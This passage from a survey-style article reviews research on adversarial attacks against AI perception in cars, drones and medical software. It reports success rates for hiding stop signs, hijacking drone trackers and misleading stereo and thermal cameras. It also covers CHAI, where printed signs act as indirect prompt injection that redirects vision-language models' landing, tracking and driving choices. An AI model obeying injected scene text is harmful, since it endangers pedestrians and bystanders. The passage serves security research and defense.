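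Wang and colleagues measured success separately at different distances. One method hid a stop sign from a research model in every image taken from 25 to 30 meters away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 meters. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%. The estimate fell to 6.6% when it accounted for the car remembering signs it had already detected, because detecting the sign on one stretch of road is then enough to defeat the attack. For the other two methods, the estimates fell from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The attacker had white-box access in all three cases.

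Accounting for memory can also change which of two attacks appears more successful. One earlier paper proposed a hiding attack and a faking attack. Judged image by image, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the faking attack. With memory included, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

These calculations come from tests on research models. The team tried only to hide signs when testing the four cars, so the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one still needs to be tested on a commercial system. Memory also doesn't explain the pattern of results across the cars. The one car that the attacks fooled remembers signs, while the one car without such a memory resisted all six set-ups. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one possible major factor, and they could not examine the software for others.

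The team could rule out maps as an explanation. A good map might include a stop sign that a car's camera misses, but no map includes signs that researchers have put on a garage roof. On a public street, a car's software could use a map for some protection against both hidden and fake signs, but the team found no evidence that the brands they tested do this.

### Three driving agents in a simulator

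Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how attacks on perception affect steering and braking, though only in the CARLA driving simulator. They tested three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, as research teams had submitted them to a public competition. The attacker knew the parameters of the network that processes the camera image, but had no access to the rest of the agent and could not alter the satellite position signal. The attack was one printed pattern in the scene, which could not change during the drive.

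The stopping attack worked on all three agents. Each normally drove the chosen stretch of straight road without trouble, but stopped and never finished the route when the pattern was there. A random pattern did not stop TCP, so the car was not just reacting to an unfamiliar object. The simulator's daylight bleached the pattern's colors, so the researchers switched off the lighting effects on the pattern. This made the attack easier than it would be on a real street, where nobody can do that.

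The steering attacks were meant to push a car into the opposing lane on the straight road, or to keep it going straight where its route turned right. At first they all failed. The pattern changed what the networks predicted, but the steering commands stayed almost the same.

The reason lies in the steps between prediction and steering. The networks in TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, which are points along the path ahead. A PID controller, a standard feedback method that uses no machine learning, converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. Both agents also have a route rule. If the waypoints lead too far from the next satellite-navigation target on the route, the agent ignores them and steers toward the target.

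To check that the rules were responsible, Wong and colleagues replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn. The cars still stayed in their lanes. When they switched off TCP's rules, the printed pattern pushed the car out of its lane. The pattern still failed when they switched off NEAT's rules, probably because of NEAT's PID controller, although a constant turn affected the steering. The controller may have absorbed the pattern's error because it was too weak or too brief, and a stronger pattern might have worked.

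For TCP, the route rules alone made a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Elsewhere, the rules might stop an attack but are not guaranteed to. Wong and colleagues report steering results for the other two agents but not for Rails, which would be a useful comparison because it predicts driving commands directly and does not use navigation targets.

The results fit the earlier distinction between degradation and redirection. The route rule can catch a redirected car because the car must leave its intended route or lane, and it has a separate record of where it should be going. A car that stops is still on its route, so this rule doesn't catch it. Designers also have good reason not to let a rule override the brakes, since the next obstacle may be a real pedestrian. The easiest way to manipulate these agents was therefore to make them stop, which the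 rest of the system is built to allow.

This protection depends on the design. A route rule relies on the position signal, so an attacker who could falsify both the camera image and the position might get past it. Wong and colleagues note that such rules also cause mistakes in ordinary driving. Car makers that move from hand-written code to a single network may remove some of these checks without replacing them. The experiment cannot show how far this has happened in commercial cars, because the three agents date from 2021 and 2022 and, as far as the researchers know, no real vehicle uses them. The later section on defenses covers whether designers can rely on such rules as a deliberate safeguard.

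### Braking for nothing

An unwanted stop can be dangerous, even though stopping is often the safest thing a car can do. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 meters before touching the brakes. If the car ahead brakes hard with no obstacle in sight, the driver behind has no reason to expect it and may be too close to stop in time.

An attacker can cause such a stop by making something look closer than it is. Many vehicles and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far it has shifted between them. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests in which a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous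 vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks.

The announcement gives no success rate or vehicle speeds. It does say that ordinary scenes can cause the same error without an attacker, which matters to safety engineers as well as security researchers.

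*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes how a perception error can make a self-driving car brake. The attacker puts a fixed camouflage pattern on another vehicle. As the self-driving car's viewing angle changes, its perception model places that vehicle further and further from its true position. The prediction module treats this drift as real movement and predicts that the other vehicle will cross the car's path, so the car brakes. In another scenario, the car gives up an attempt to overtake.

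Driving software can often discard an error that lasts only one frame. The error this attack creates develops smoothly, as a real change of course would, so tracking and prediction don't filter it out. The attack worked on several set-ups, but the study covered a limited range of models and driving systems. The braking example is a single case, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

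The abandoned overtaking attempt would be hard to recognize as an attack, because a passenger would probably take it for caution. An attacker who wanted to slow one car down, or keep it behind a particular vehicle, would have succeeded without causing any visible failure.

### Adding more sensors

Sensor fusion should make these attacks harder, since an attacker who fools the camera still has to deal with the lidar and radar. How much it helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree, and no rule for combining two sensors makes it as hard as possible both to hide a real object and to fake one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can fool each of two sensors 30% of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, the attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, which works 9% of the time, but only one to fake a pedestrian, which works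 51% of the time. If the car requires both sensors to agree, hiding a pedestrian works 51% of the time and faking one works 9% of the time.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the car merges the resulting lists of objects. In early fusion, a network combines the sensors' data before detecting any objects, and training determines how much weight each sensor gets. An engineer may not know in advance which sensor will dominate when their data conflicts.

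The multiplication also assumes that the sensors fail independently. An object in the road has a color, a shape and a surface that reflects laser light and radio waves, so it can mislead a camera, a lidar and a radar at the same time. Khan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects interfered with all three at once and got past the checks between them. Random faults in different sensors may be close to independent, but an attacker looks for ways to make the sensors fail together. A later section explains how this affects safety calculations that rely on redundancy.

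Sensor fusion is widespread, but few studies have tested attacks on it. Of the 48 studies of attacks on car perception that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 7 targeted fusion systems, and some of those interfered with just one sensor. Khan and colleagues identify only four studies in which an attack affected several sensors in a coordinated way. Many papers on single-sensor attacks recommend fusion as a defense without checking that it would stop the attack they describe.

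Khan and colleagues give practical reasons for the gap. Fusion experiments need expensive equipment and people who understand optics, radar signals and machine learning. They also need access to a commercial vehicle's fusion software, which few academic researchers have.

Khan and colleagues edited files of recorded street scenes to insert pictures of pedestrians and matching lidar points at the same places. An early-fusion system then reported pedestrians who were not there, which shows that consistent false data can deceive the fusion step. Doing this on a road would be harder, because the attacker would have to create both signals at a distance and line them up in space and time while the car was moving. Khan and colleagues describe several physical obstacles to this and do not claim to have overcome them.

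### A second lens and a heat camera

A second camera is the simplest sensor to add, but it does not guarantee protection against an attack on the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers tampered with one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other alone. In part of the picture, the camera then reported a continuous surface about 2 meters ahead, although the real surface was 21 meters away. Stereo software needs both images to measure distance, so it cannot rely on the clean image to correct the corrupted one.

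The attacker in that experiment had to reach the camera, which is harder than placing an object beside a road. But the damage then needs no power or signal and stays with the car. None of the three kinds of defense the researchers tried fully removed the effect. They suggest that the car would have to inspect the camera's optics, because checking the depth values is not enough.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, changed the appearance of objects in front of the camera without altering the camera itself. In simulation, a stereo system could no longer separate a specially textured human figure from the background in its depth map. The second lens made the attack harder, because a texture had little effect unless it accounted for both views. They also ran the attack on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and found that the wrong distances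 affected the whole system.

A car depends most on thermal cameras in darkness and fog, when its other cameras work least well. Thermal cameras work in these conditions because they form an image from the heat that people and objects give off. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied three thermal camera models made for autonomous systems. These cameras have to compress a wide range of temperatures into a limited number of brightness levels. An added heat source can change that compression so much that a pedestrian almost disappears into the background. Other weaknesses in the cameras' processing can leave false shapes in the image, some of which remain for minutes after the heat source is gone.

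The attacker needed to know how the camera processes heat but did not need access to the vehicle or its detection models. On a standard set of thermal road images, the attack reduced mean average precision for pedestrians, a common score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, by up to 50%. It reduced the score by 45% in models that fuse thermal and ordinary images, so adding an ordinary camera helped very little. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attack made detectors miss up to 100% of pedestrians and created false obstacles in up to 91% of attempts.

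These results are component-level, even though they come from a moving car. They measure only what the detectors reported, and a planner might still have ignored a false obstacle or had lidar data that contradicted it. These checks may be less reliable at night, according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks. Driving systems often give more weight to thermal detections when visible-light images lose contrast, so one false thermal reading can determine the outcome even though the car has several sensors.

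### Model cars and robotaxis

Nguyen and colleagues measured how wrong predictions affect a car's driving when few components separate the network from the steering. They used two kinds of small model car, each with one camera, no sensor fusion and a simple controller that turned the network's output directly into steering. The cars moved at 1 to 2 meters per second. Each 13-second run began with five seconds of normal driving before the attack.

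Projecting false road markings in front of the car caused large changes in steering. The car's computer ran at its normal speed throughout, so a monitor that checked only for overload or delay would have missed the attack. Altering the camera images inside the software also changed the steering, but it slowed the computer noticeably because the attack program was running on the car itself. Delaying or dropping camera frames caused obvious lag but little change in steering.

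Some of the tests went beyond perception, including one that overwrote the steering commands after the network had produced them. In most of the tests, the attacker had already broken into the car's software. The projection needed no such access, so it is the most relevant result here. However, the test car was toy-sized and followed a marked track, which is very different from a full-size car with route rules, several sensors and a planner.

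Tests outside the laboratory are uncommon. Only 15 of the 48 studies reviewed by Khan and colleagues included any real-world testing, which can mean pointing a camera at an altered sign outdoors. Even fewer tested in a range of weather and light.

None of the vehicle tests described here used a robotaxi in commercial service. Wang and colleagues tested driver-assistance systems, Nguyen and colleagues used model cars, and the Florida team used a vehicle at the university's test site. Bhupathiraju and colleagues name Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among the companies that have put thermal cameras on their vehicles, but they tested the cameras and research models, not those companies' driving systems.

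Results from other vehicles may not apply to robotaxis. A Waymo car has several kinds of sensor, so it might ignore a false object that would stop a car with only cameras. But it has no driver to see that the road is clear and press the accelerator, so if a false object did stop it, it could stay stopped for longer.

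## How can a drone be misled by what it sees?

In the simulated driving tests, a route rule kept cars in their lanes because it had a separate record of where each car should go. A drone following a person has no such record. The person may walk anywhere, so no flight path is obviously wrong, and the drone goes wherever its tracking software places the target.

Many camera drones on sale have a follow mode of this kind, and US police departments use it to track people, according to *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have also built drones that choose an emergency landing site from a camera image. In the war in Ukraine, drones use learned models to recognize military equipment, to navigate and to fly the last stretch to a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study drawing on dozens of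 interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate of strikes at 10% to 20% with manual control and 70% to 80% with autonomous navigation. Jamming explains much of the difference, since it can cut the pilot's radio link. It also blocks satellite navigation. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, expects this to push more long-range drones toward onboard AI.

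Accounts differ on how much these drones decide by themselves. In July, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) said that every drone still needed at least one human operator. In August, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reported a Ukrainian finding that AI had chosen the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says that drones are not yet fully autonomous but that both armies are moving quickly toward full autonomy.

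### A goal in the shape of a box

The user starts the follow mode by marking a person on the screen. The tracker, usually a neural network, keeps the person's image as a reference and searches each new frame for the best match. It returns a box around the match and a confidence score. The flight controller turns and shifts the drone to keep the box centered in the frame, and flies the drone forward or backward to keep the box at its original size.

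Box size stands in for distance because things look smaller when they are farther away. A person of height H at distance d has a height of kH/d in the image, where k depends on the camera. If the drone starts at distance d₀, the controller tries to hold the box at kH/d₀. Now suppose that an attack makes the tracker's box cover only a fraction s of the person's height. The controller stops adjusting when

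s × kH/d = kH/d₀, which means d = s × d₀.

A drone may follow a person by keeping the box drawn around them in its camera image at a set size. If an attacker makes that box half as tall as it should be, a drone that began 12 meters away will settle at 6 meters. The controller responds as it would if the person were walking away, and the drone closes the gap as its developers intended. An attacker who controls the size of the box can therefore control the drone's distance from the person without changing its policy.

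This removes much of the difficulty of redirecting robot arms, where the attacker had to produce a different action at each stage of a task. With a drone, a steady error in one number is enough, because the drone changes course on its own as it tries to correct that error.

### Pulling a drone closer

Xie and colleagues tested the idea with a patterned umbrella, which the person being followed opens toward the drone. They first ran white-box tests on four research trackers. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone toward the umbrella instead of flying it. The experimenter stopped when the tracker's box was back at its original size, and the team recorded the distance.

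With all four trackers, the drone ended every run within 9 meters of the umbrella, but the runs started 6 to 12 meters away, so some began inside that limit. The results at half a meter, close enough for a collision, are more informative. When the attack made the box shrink further as the drone approached, the drone came that close in every run with two of the trackers. Without this further shrinking, the drone settled farther away, as the formula predicts for a fixed s, and did not come within half a meter with any tracker.

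The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without any knowledge of their tracking software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

Xie and colleagues caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, which has a range of nine meters. The drone's controller screen showed the tracking box locked onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 meters per second, so the shrinking box convincingly explains why it approached. They suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashing because it checks the state of its tracking in ways that the two lighter models do not.

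Six successes in ten flights would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the team's umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, and patterns prepared for one research tracker mostly did poorly on the others. On recorded video, the attack's average score across the four trackers fell from 53.6% to 34.0% when both the person and the place were new.

A detector that flags odd tracking results may not help much against attackers who plan for it. One existing detector checks whether the tracking box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of ordinary attacks, but for only 2.8% of attacks designed with the detector in mind.

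Stalkers also use drones with a follow mode, and Xie and colleagues point out that the "attacker" under the umbrella could be someone trying to stop a stalker.

### Switching to another target

An attacker can also move the box to someone else without changing its size. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) did this with sound in *Banshee*. A drone's camera usually sits on a gimbal, a motorized mount that steadies the picture by countering any rotation its motion sensor registers. Certain sounds make the sensor register rotation that is not happening, so the gimbal swings the camera to compensate. Trackers rely on things moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so after a sudden swing the tracker may pick up a different person or car as its target.

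The team measured how two commercial gimbals respond to sound and built that response into a flight simulator, where they tested five trackers on pedestrians and vehicles. On average, the tracker switched to the attacker's chosen object in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. The headline success rate of 93.6% combines these two quite different outcomes. An operator can see that a drone has lost its target and select it again, whereas a drone that has switched keeps flying normally while following the wrong target.

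The simulations also tested an untargeted disturbance, strong and gusty wind, which is a comparison many redirection studies leave out. In the wind, one tracker lost its target in 75% of trials but never switched to the other object. The highest switching rate for any tracker was 17.6% in wind and 11.1% in calm air, and two of the five trackers never switched in either. Random camera shake mostly degrades tracking, and redirecting a tracker to another object requires a push in the right direction.

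More sophisticated trackers were not harder to mislead. DaSiamRPN, a version of SiamRPN with added protection against look-alikes, switched targets in 92.6% and 97.2% of trials on the two gimbals, compared with 83.3% and 90.2% for SiamRPN. A motion-based tracker that compensates for camera movement also switched more often than a simpler one. Li and colleagues think the sturdier designs hold on to a wrong target where a weaker one would have lost it. The robot-arm experiments left open whether more capable systems are easier to redirect, and these results suggest they can be. However, the gaps are only 5 to 10 percentage points, about as much as some trackers varied between repeated runs.

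In physical tests, the switching rate averaged 79.1%, or 95.5% with lost targets included. The drone sat on a bench in ten of the eleven conditions behind that average. In the eleventh, a commercial drone, unnamed at the manufacturer's request, hovered at about 5 meters and used its built-in tracker, which the researchers knew nothing about. The tracker switched targets in 60% of trials and lost the target in another 20%.

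That flight test required a sound-emitting device on the drone itself, so an attacker would have needed physical access to the drone beforehand. The attack also worked through the air, but only in a bench test with a loudspeaker right next to the gimbal. A longer-range attack is so far only a proposal that relies on other researchers' equipment. The attacker also needs an identical gimbal to study in advance, a second target within a few meters of the first, and live measurements of where the drone and both targets are. The team did not test crowds, where the tracker would have many other people to switch to. The tracker switched targets less often when the drone flew higher or when its camera took 60 frames a second instead of 30.

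### Words in the scene

Unlike the trackers above, which match pictures, a newer kind of drone software uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and responds with text or actions. An operator can type "find the red pickup" and the model will judge which vehicle fits. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a readable sign in front of the camera can change the model's answer.

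A vision-language model computes an output y = f(p, I) from the operator's written prompt p and an image I. It converts the image and the prompt into lists of numbers of the same kind, which a language model then combines. By that stage, the operator's words and the words on a sign are both just input with a meaning. Only training teaches the model to follow the operator's words and treat the sign as part of the scene, and that training is imperfect. Security researchers call this weakness indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction enters through material that the model was only supposed to read.

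These systems would do their jobs worse if they ignored all text in a scene to avoid being misled by it. A car has to obey a road worker's sign, and a drone searching for a particular city's patrol car has to read the lettering on the door.

Burbano and colleagues tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5, on three tasks. In the landing task, the drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and one with people on it, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded one. In the tracking task, a research system called CloudTrack looked for a police car, and the sign was on a civilian car. The driving task used DriveLM, another research system, which answers a series of questions about six camera images before choosing a maneuver. The attacker could query the target model and knew the task and the operator's standing prompt, but not the model's parameters.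 The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Model | No sign | Attacker's sign | Same sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Emergency landing | InternVL2.5 | 15.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
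| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 29.4% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for tracking, 95.5%, than its detailed results do. InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's driving command 54.7% of the time with the sign present, but it also did so more than a quarter of the time with no sign, so the sign accounts for only about 25 percentage points.

On new images, the signs misled GPT-4o more often than the smaller model, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the examples they show, which suggests the models were responding to what the words meant. A conventional adversarial pattern without words was far less effective. Against a third model, it raised the landing attack's success rate from 0% to 10%, and to 40% when it filled 64% of the image.

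The models' written explanations show the sign overriding other evidence. In one driving scene, GPT-4o identified the pedestrians on the crossing but still chose to turn into their path because this followed the traffic signals. In a simulated landing, the drone's model chose a roof strewn with debris over a clear one because only the first was labelled as safe. That label and the false lettering on the civilian car were false statements, not orders, so a model trained never to take orders from signs might still have been misled by both.

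Holding up a sign is often not enough. In the paper's opening examples, the driving model stopped for pedestrians despite two signs urging it on, then moved off when one of those signs reappeared with a different design. Plain black-and-white signs worked against GPT-4o 86.5% of the time in the tracking task but only 25.5% of the time in the landing task. Wording mattered more than appearance. In the tracking task, signs with unsuitable text never worked on GPT-4o, even after the team refined their design.

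Most of these figures come from answers to single images, with no flight controller or brakes involved, but two other tests came closer to a working machine. In a flight simulator, a drone that had always landed on the safer of two roofs went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs, though all the runs used the same two roofs and the same approach. The other test used a small robotic car with a second vehicle blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. With a printed sign in view, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 87.8% of the time in one arrangement and 92.5% in another, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL2.5 did so 54.3% and 42.1% of the time, compared with 17.4% without a sign. The team evaluated the attack on photographs taken in varied light and positions, so these are probably rates of wrong commands, not collisions.

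### How near these tests are to drones in use

*FlyTrap* comes closest to a practical attack, because it worked in flight on three products that anyone can buy. *Banshee* affected one commercial drone, under conditions that few attackers could arrange. *CHAI* did not test its attack on a real drone in flight. Developers can connect a general-purpose vision-language model to commercial flight controllers, but CloudTrack and DriveLM are research systems. Results from 2024 models are also weak evidence of how newer models respond to signs.

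None of the three tested a military drone. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap onboard chips. A model that only recognizes vehicles cannot follow a written command, and Burbano and colleagues say that their attack needs a vision-language model. A large model running on a distant server would need a radio link, which jamming can block. The attacks on trackers are more relevant because, as NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* reports, many newer Ukrainian systems are designed to keep tracking a target under jamming. The polystyrene drones that RFE/RL describes reportedly let an operator pick an object and leave the drone to finish the attack. If the tracker switches targets after that, there may be no one able to notice.

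### Few spare sensors and nowhere to stop

A car can easily carry lidar, radar and a powerful computer, but every extra gram and watt shortens a small drone's flight, so most follow modes depend on a camera. The same limits rule out some protections. Li and colleagues describe soundproofing the motion sensor as costly and likely to require a redesign of the gimbal. A higher frame rate would help, but it would leave the onboard computer less time to process each picture. Xie and colleagues dismiss one published defense for trackers because it runs too slowly to use in flight.

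A drone also lacks a car's simplest fallback, which is to stop. Braking is sometimes dangerous on a road, but once stopped, a car can usually stay where it is. A drone with several rotors can hover only until its battery runs down, and only if it can still determine its position. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover at all. Flying home also requires a position fix, which jamming may have blocked. Cutting the motors drops the drone on whatever is underneath.

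Landing is the remaining choice, but the drone has to find a clear place to land, often with the camera and models that the attacker has already misled. The *CHAI* landing test targeted this emergency procedure. Even hovering can help an attacker, because a drone that detects something wrong and stops 6 meters from the umbrella is still within range of the net. Designers can often make a car stop by default when its perception is in doubt, but for a drone they have to work out the safest response for each place and phase of flight.

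### When the other side is expected to interfere

Delivery drones rarely face deliberate attackers, but military drones will meet people who want to deceive them on most missions. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, reported on June 1 that Russian trucks had appeared in bold disruptive paint, apparently to confuse machine vision. In 2023, Russian aircraft appeared with tires on their wings. RFE/RL reports that a US military technology official later cited this as a classic way to hide a plane from a recognition model.

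Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explains that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the model was trained on. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. CSIS likewise finds that recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data, and reports that they can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people. None of these accounts measures how often paint, decoys or other camouflage fool the models.

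Paint that hides a truck degrades the drone's performance, while a decoy redirects the drone to a worthless object. Neither attack requires access to the drone's software, but war can provide that access. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of the drone that killed three people in July. If a wreck also yields the network's parameters, the other side has white-box access. For a commercial car, assuming that an attacker has such access is mostly a precaution. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard AI software to make captured drones harder to reverse engineer.

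## What can manipulated inputs do in medicine?

An attacker who wants to change a patient's treatment usually has to get a false result past a clinician. But sometimes the clinician has a motive to cheat, or nobody checks the result before it takes effect.

### How much medical software decides by itself

An image classifier picks one answer from a short list, such as "benign" or "malignant". A few can make a diagnosis without a clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes, in April 2018, as Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*.

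Vision-language models write their findings in sentences and can handle many kinds of image. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues report in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) that these models are increasingly part of clinical work. Their role is mostly advisory. In July 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues still wrote in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* that using the models during operations would first require better safeguards.

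A learned dosing policy recommends or sets the amount of a drug. In hospitals, these policies are still research projects or only advise doctors. Insulin systems can send a dose to a pump, though some designs require the patient to approve it first.

### A policy for heparin

The 2018 paper on redirecting Pong agents mentioned medicine as an area at risk. The medical work it cited was *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples* (Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford, 2016), which trained a policy to dose heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much heparin causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so doctors give a first dose, measure the patient's clotting time (aPTT) four to six hours later, and adjust the dose.

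The policy's reward depends on the clotting time in seconds:

r = 2 / (1 + e^−(aPTT − 60)) − 2 / (1 + e^−(aPTT − 100)) − 1

The reward is close to 1 when the clotting time is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 outside that range. The change is abrupt, with the reward rising from about −0.9 at 57 seconds to about 0.9 at 63 seconds.

Nemati and colleagues trained their policy on 80% of the intensive-care records of 4,470 patients and tested it on the rest. In the test records, patients whose actual doses had been closest to the policy's recommendations had the best rewards. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because no patient received a dose on the policy's advice. Patients who respond to heparin in the usual way might get ordinary doses and stay in range whether or not the policy is good. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* also notes that nobody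 knows the ideal dosing policy, so researchers have to judge the model on what might have happened.

Later work has used more data but still keeps the doctor involved. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* describes a policy for advising doctors on doses of warfarin, another anti-clotting drug. The policy was built on records of 22,502 trial patients and checked against 5,730 others. For sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, *TECM* (2025) treats heparin strategies learned from data as a research topic and notes that doctors still dispute whether heparin helps these patients.

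An attacker who made the clotting time look too short could, in principle, get such a policy to recommend more heparin for a patient who already had enough. But the policy also uses many other measurements, so one false value might not change the dose.

### Attacks on dosing have little evidence behind them

The published attacks on dosing systems concern blood sugar, and there appear to be none on heparin or warfarin policies. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, studied an app that forecasts a patient's glucose and suggests an insulin dose. They assumed the pump and the company's server were secure. The attacker used a known weakness in the wireless link to alter only the readings sent from the glucose meter to the app, which was enough to make the forecast wrong. They attacked a public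 model because the maker of the commercial app they had in mind does not disclose its own.

In *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), the attacker wants the model to forecast high blood sugar when the patient's is normal or already low. Insulin given in response would lower it further, which can be fatal. The patient has to approve each dose, but that may not help much because, in the system Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the app shows the patient the same false readings that it sends to the model.

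Both of these attacks target a forecast, which other software converts into a dose. *ReLUSyn* (2021) considers a network that sets the dose itself, in a model of an artificial pancreas. The network takes in about three hours of glucose readings and past doses and outputs the next dose. The attacker aims for an overdose that builds up over many injections, each within the permitted maximum, so a cap on single doses would not prevent it.

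These few studies rely on models and recorded data. They support the claim that false readings can mislead software used for dosing, but they can't be used to estimate how often an attack would injure a patient. A patient might feel unwell, eat something or take a finger-prick test, which could prevent harm.

### Three image classifiers and a billing department

Research on medical images started earlier and has produced much more data. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modeled on leading systems of the time. One checked photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, another checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third checked close-up photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. The table shows how often each was correct.

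| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, prepared on another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible adversarial patch, prepared on another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, showing that covering part of the picture does far less damage than an adversarial patch. The "other model" had the same architecture as the target, so attackers who used it knew more about the target than a true outsider would.

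Perturbations to medical images also do not have to work despite changes in distance and angle, as those on road signs do, because technicians take the images in standard positions and lighting. However, an attacker needs access to the image file to make an invisible change.

Hospital staff and insurers often have that access, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that some of them also have a motive. American insurers pay for each procedure and use software to screen the claims. Many doctors and hospitals already shape their records to get claims through. In upcoding, for example, they bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The article puts medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion.

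Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking whose skin was in the picture, the dermatologist could instead make invisible changes to the right patient's image. Insurers have the opposite incentive. One that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found disease could save money by subtly altering images of mild cases so that the classifier called them healthy.

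Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care. The later attacks described below were also experiments, so the billing argument is still a prediction based on people's motives.

One of the article's hypothetical cases is something many people would not call an attack. A doctor words a record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve a painkiller that the patient badly needs. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that such "attacks" look a lot like the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations might do more harm than good. His objection has force in cases like the painkiller, because whether an input counts as adversarial depends on whose goal the software serves, and an insurer's goal is not always the patient's.

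### A wrong diagnosis or a chosen one

An attacker who manipulates a medical system's inputs can cause random wrong diagnoses (degradation) or a specific diagnosis chosen because it triggers a payment, a prescription or a missed treatment (redirection). In redirection, the clinician or insurer who acts on the diagnosis completes the attack.

A classifier's accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how much a fraudster could gain. In a hypothetical set of 100 moles, 10 are melanomas, and a classifier that is always right leads the insurer to pay for 10 removals. An attack that reverses every answer lowers accuracy to 0% and gets 90 removals approved, but it also blocks payment for the 10 real cancers. A fraudster would prefer an attack that makes the classifier call every mole malignant, which gets all 100 removals approved and lowers accuracy less, to 10%.

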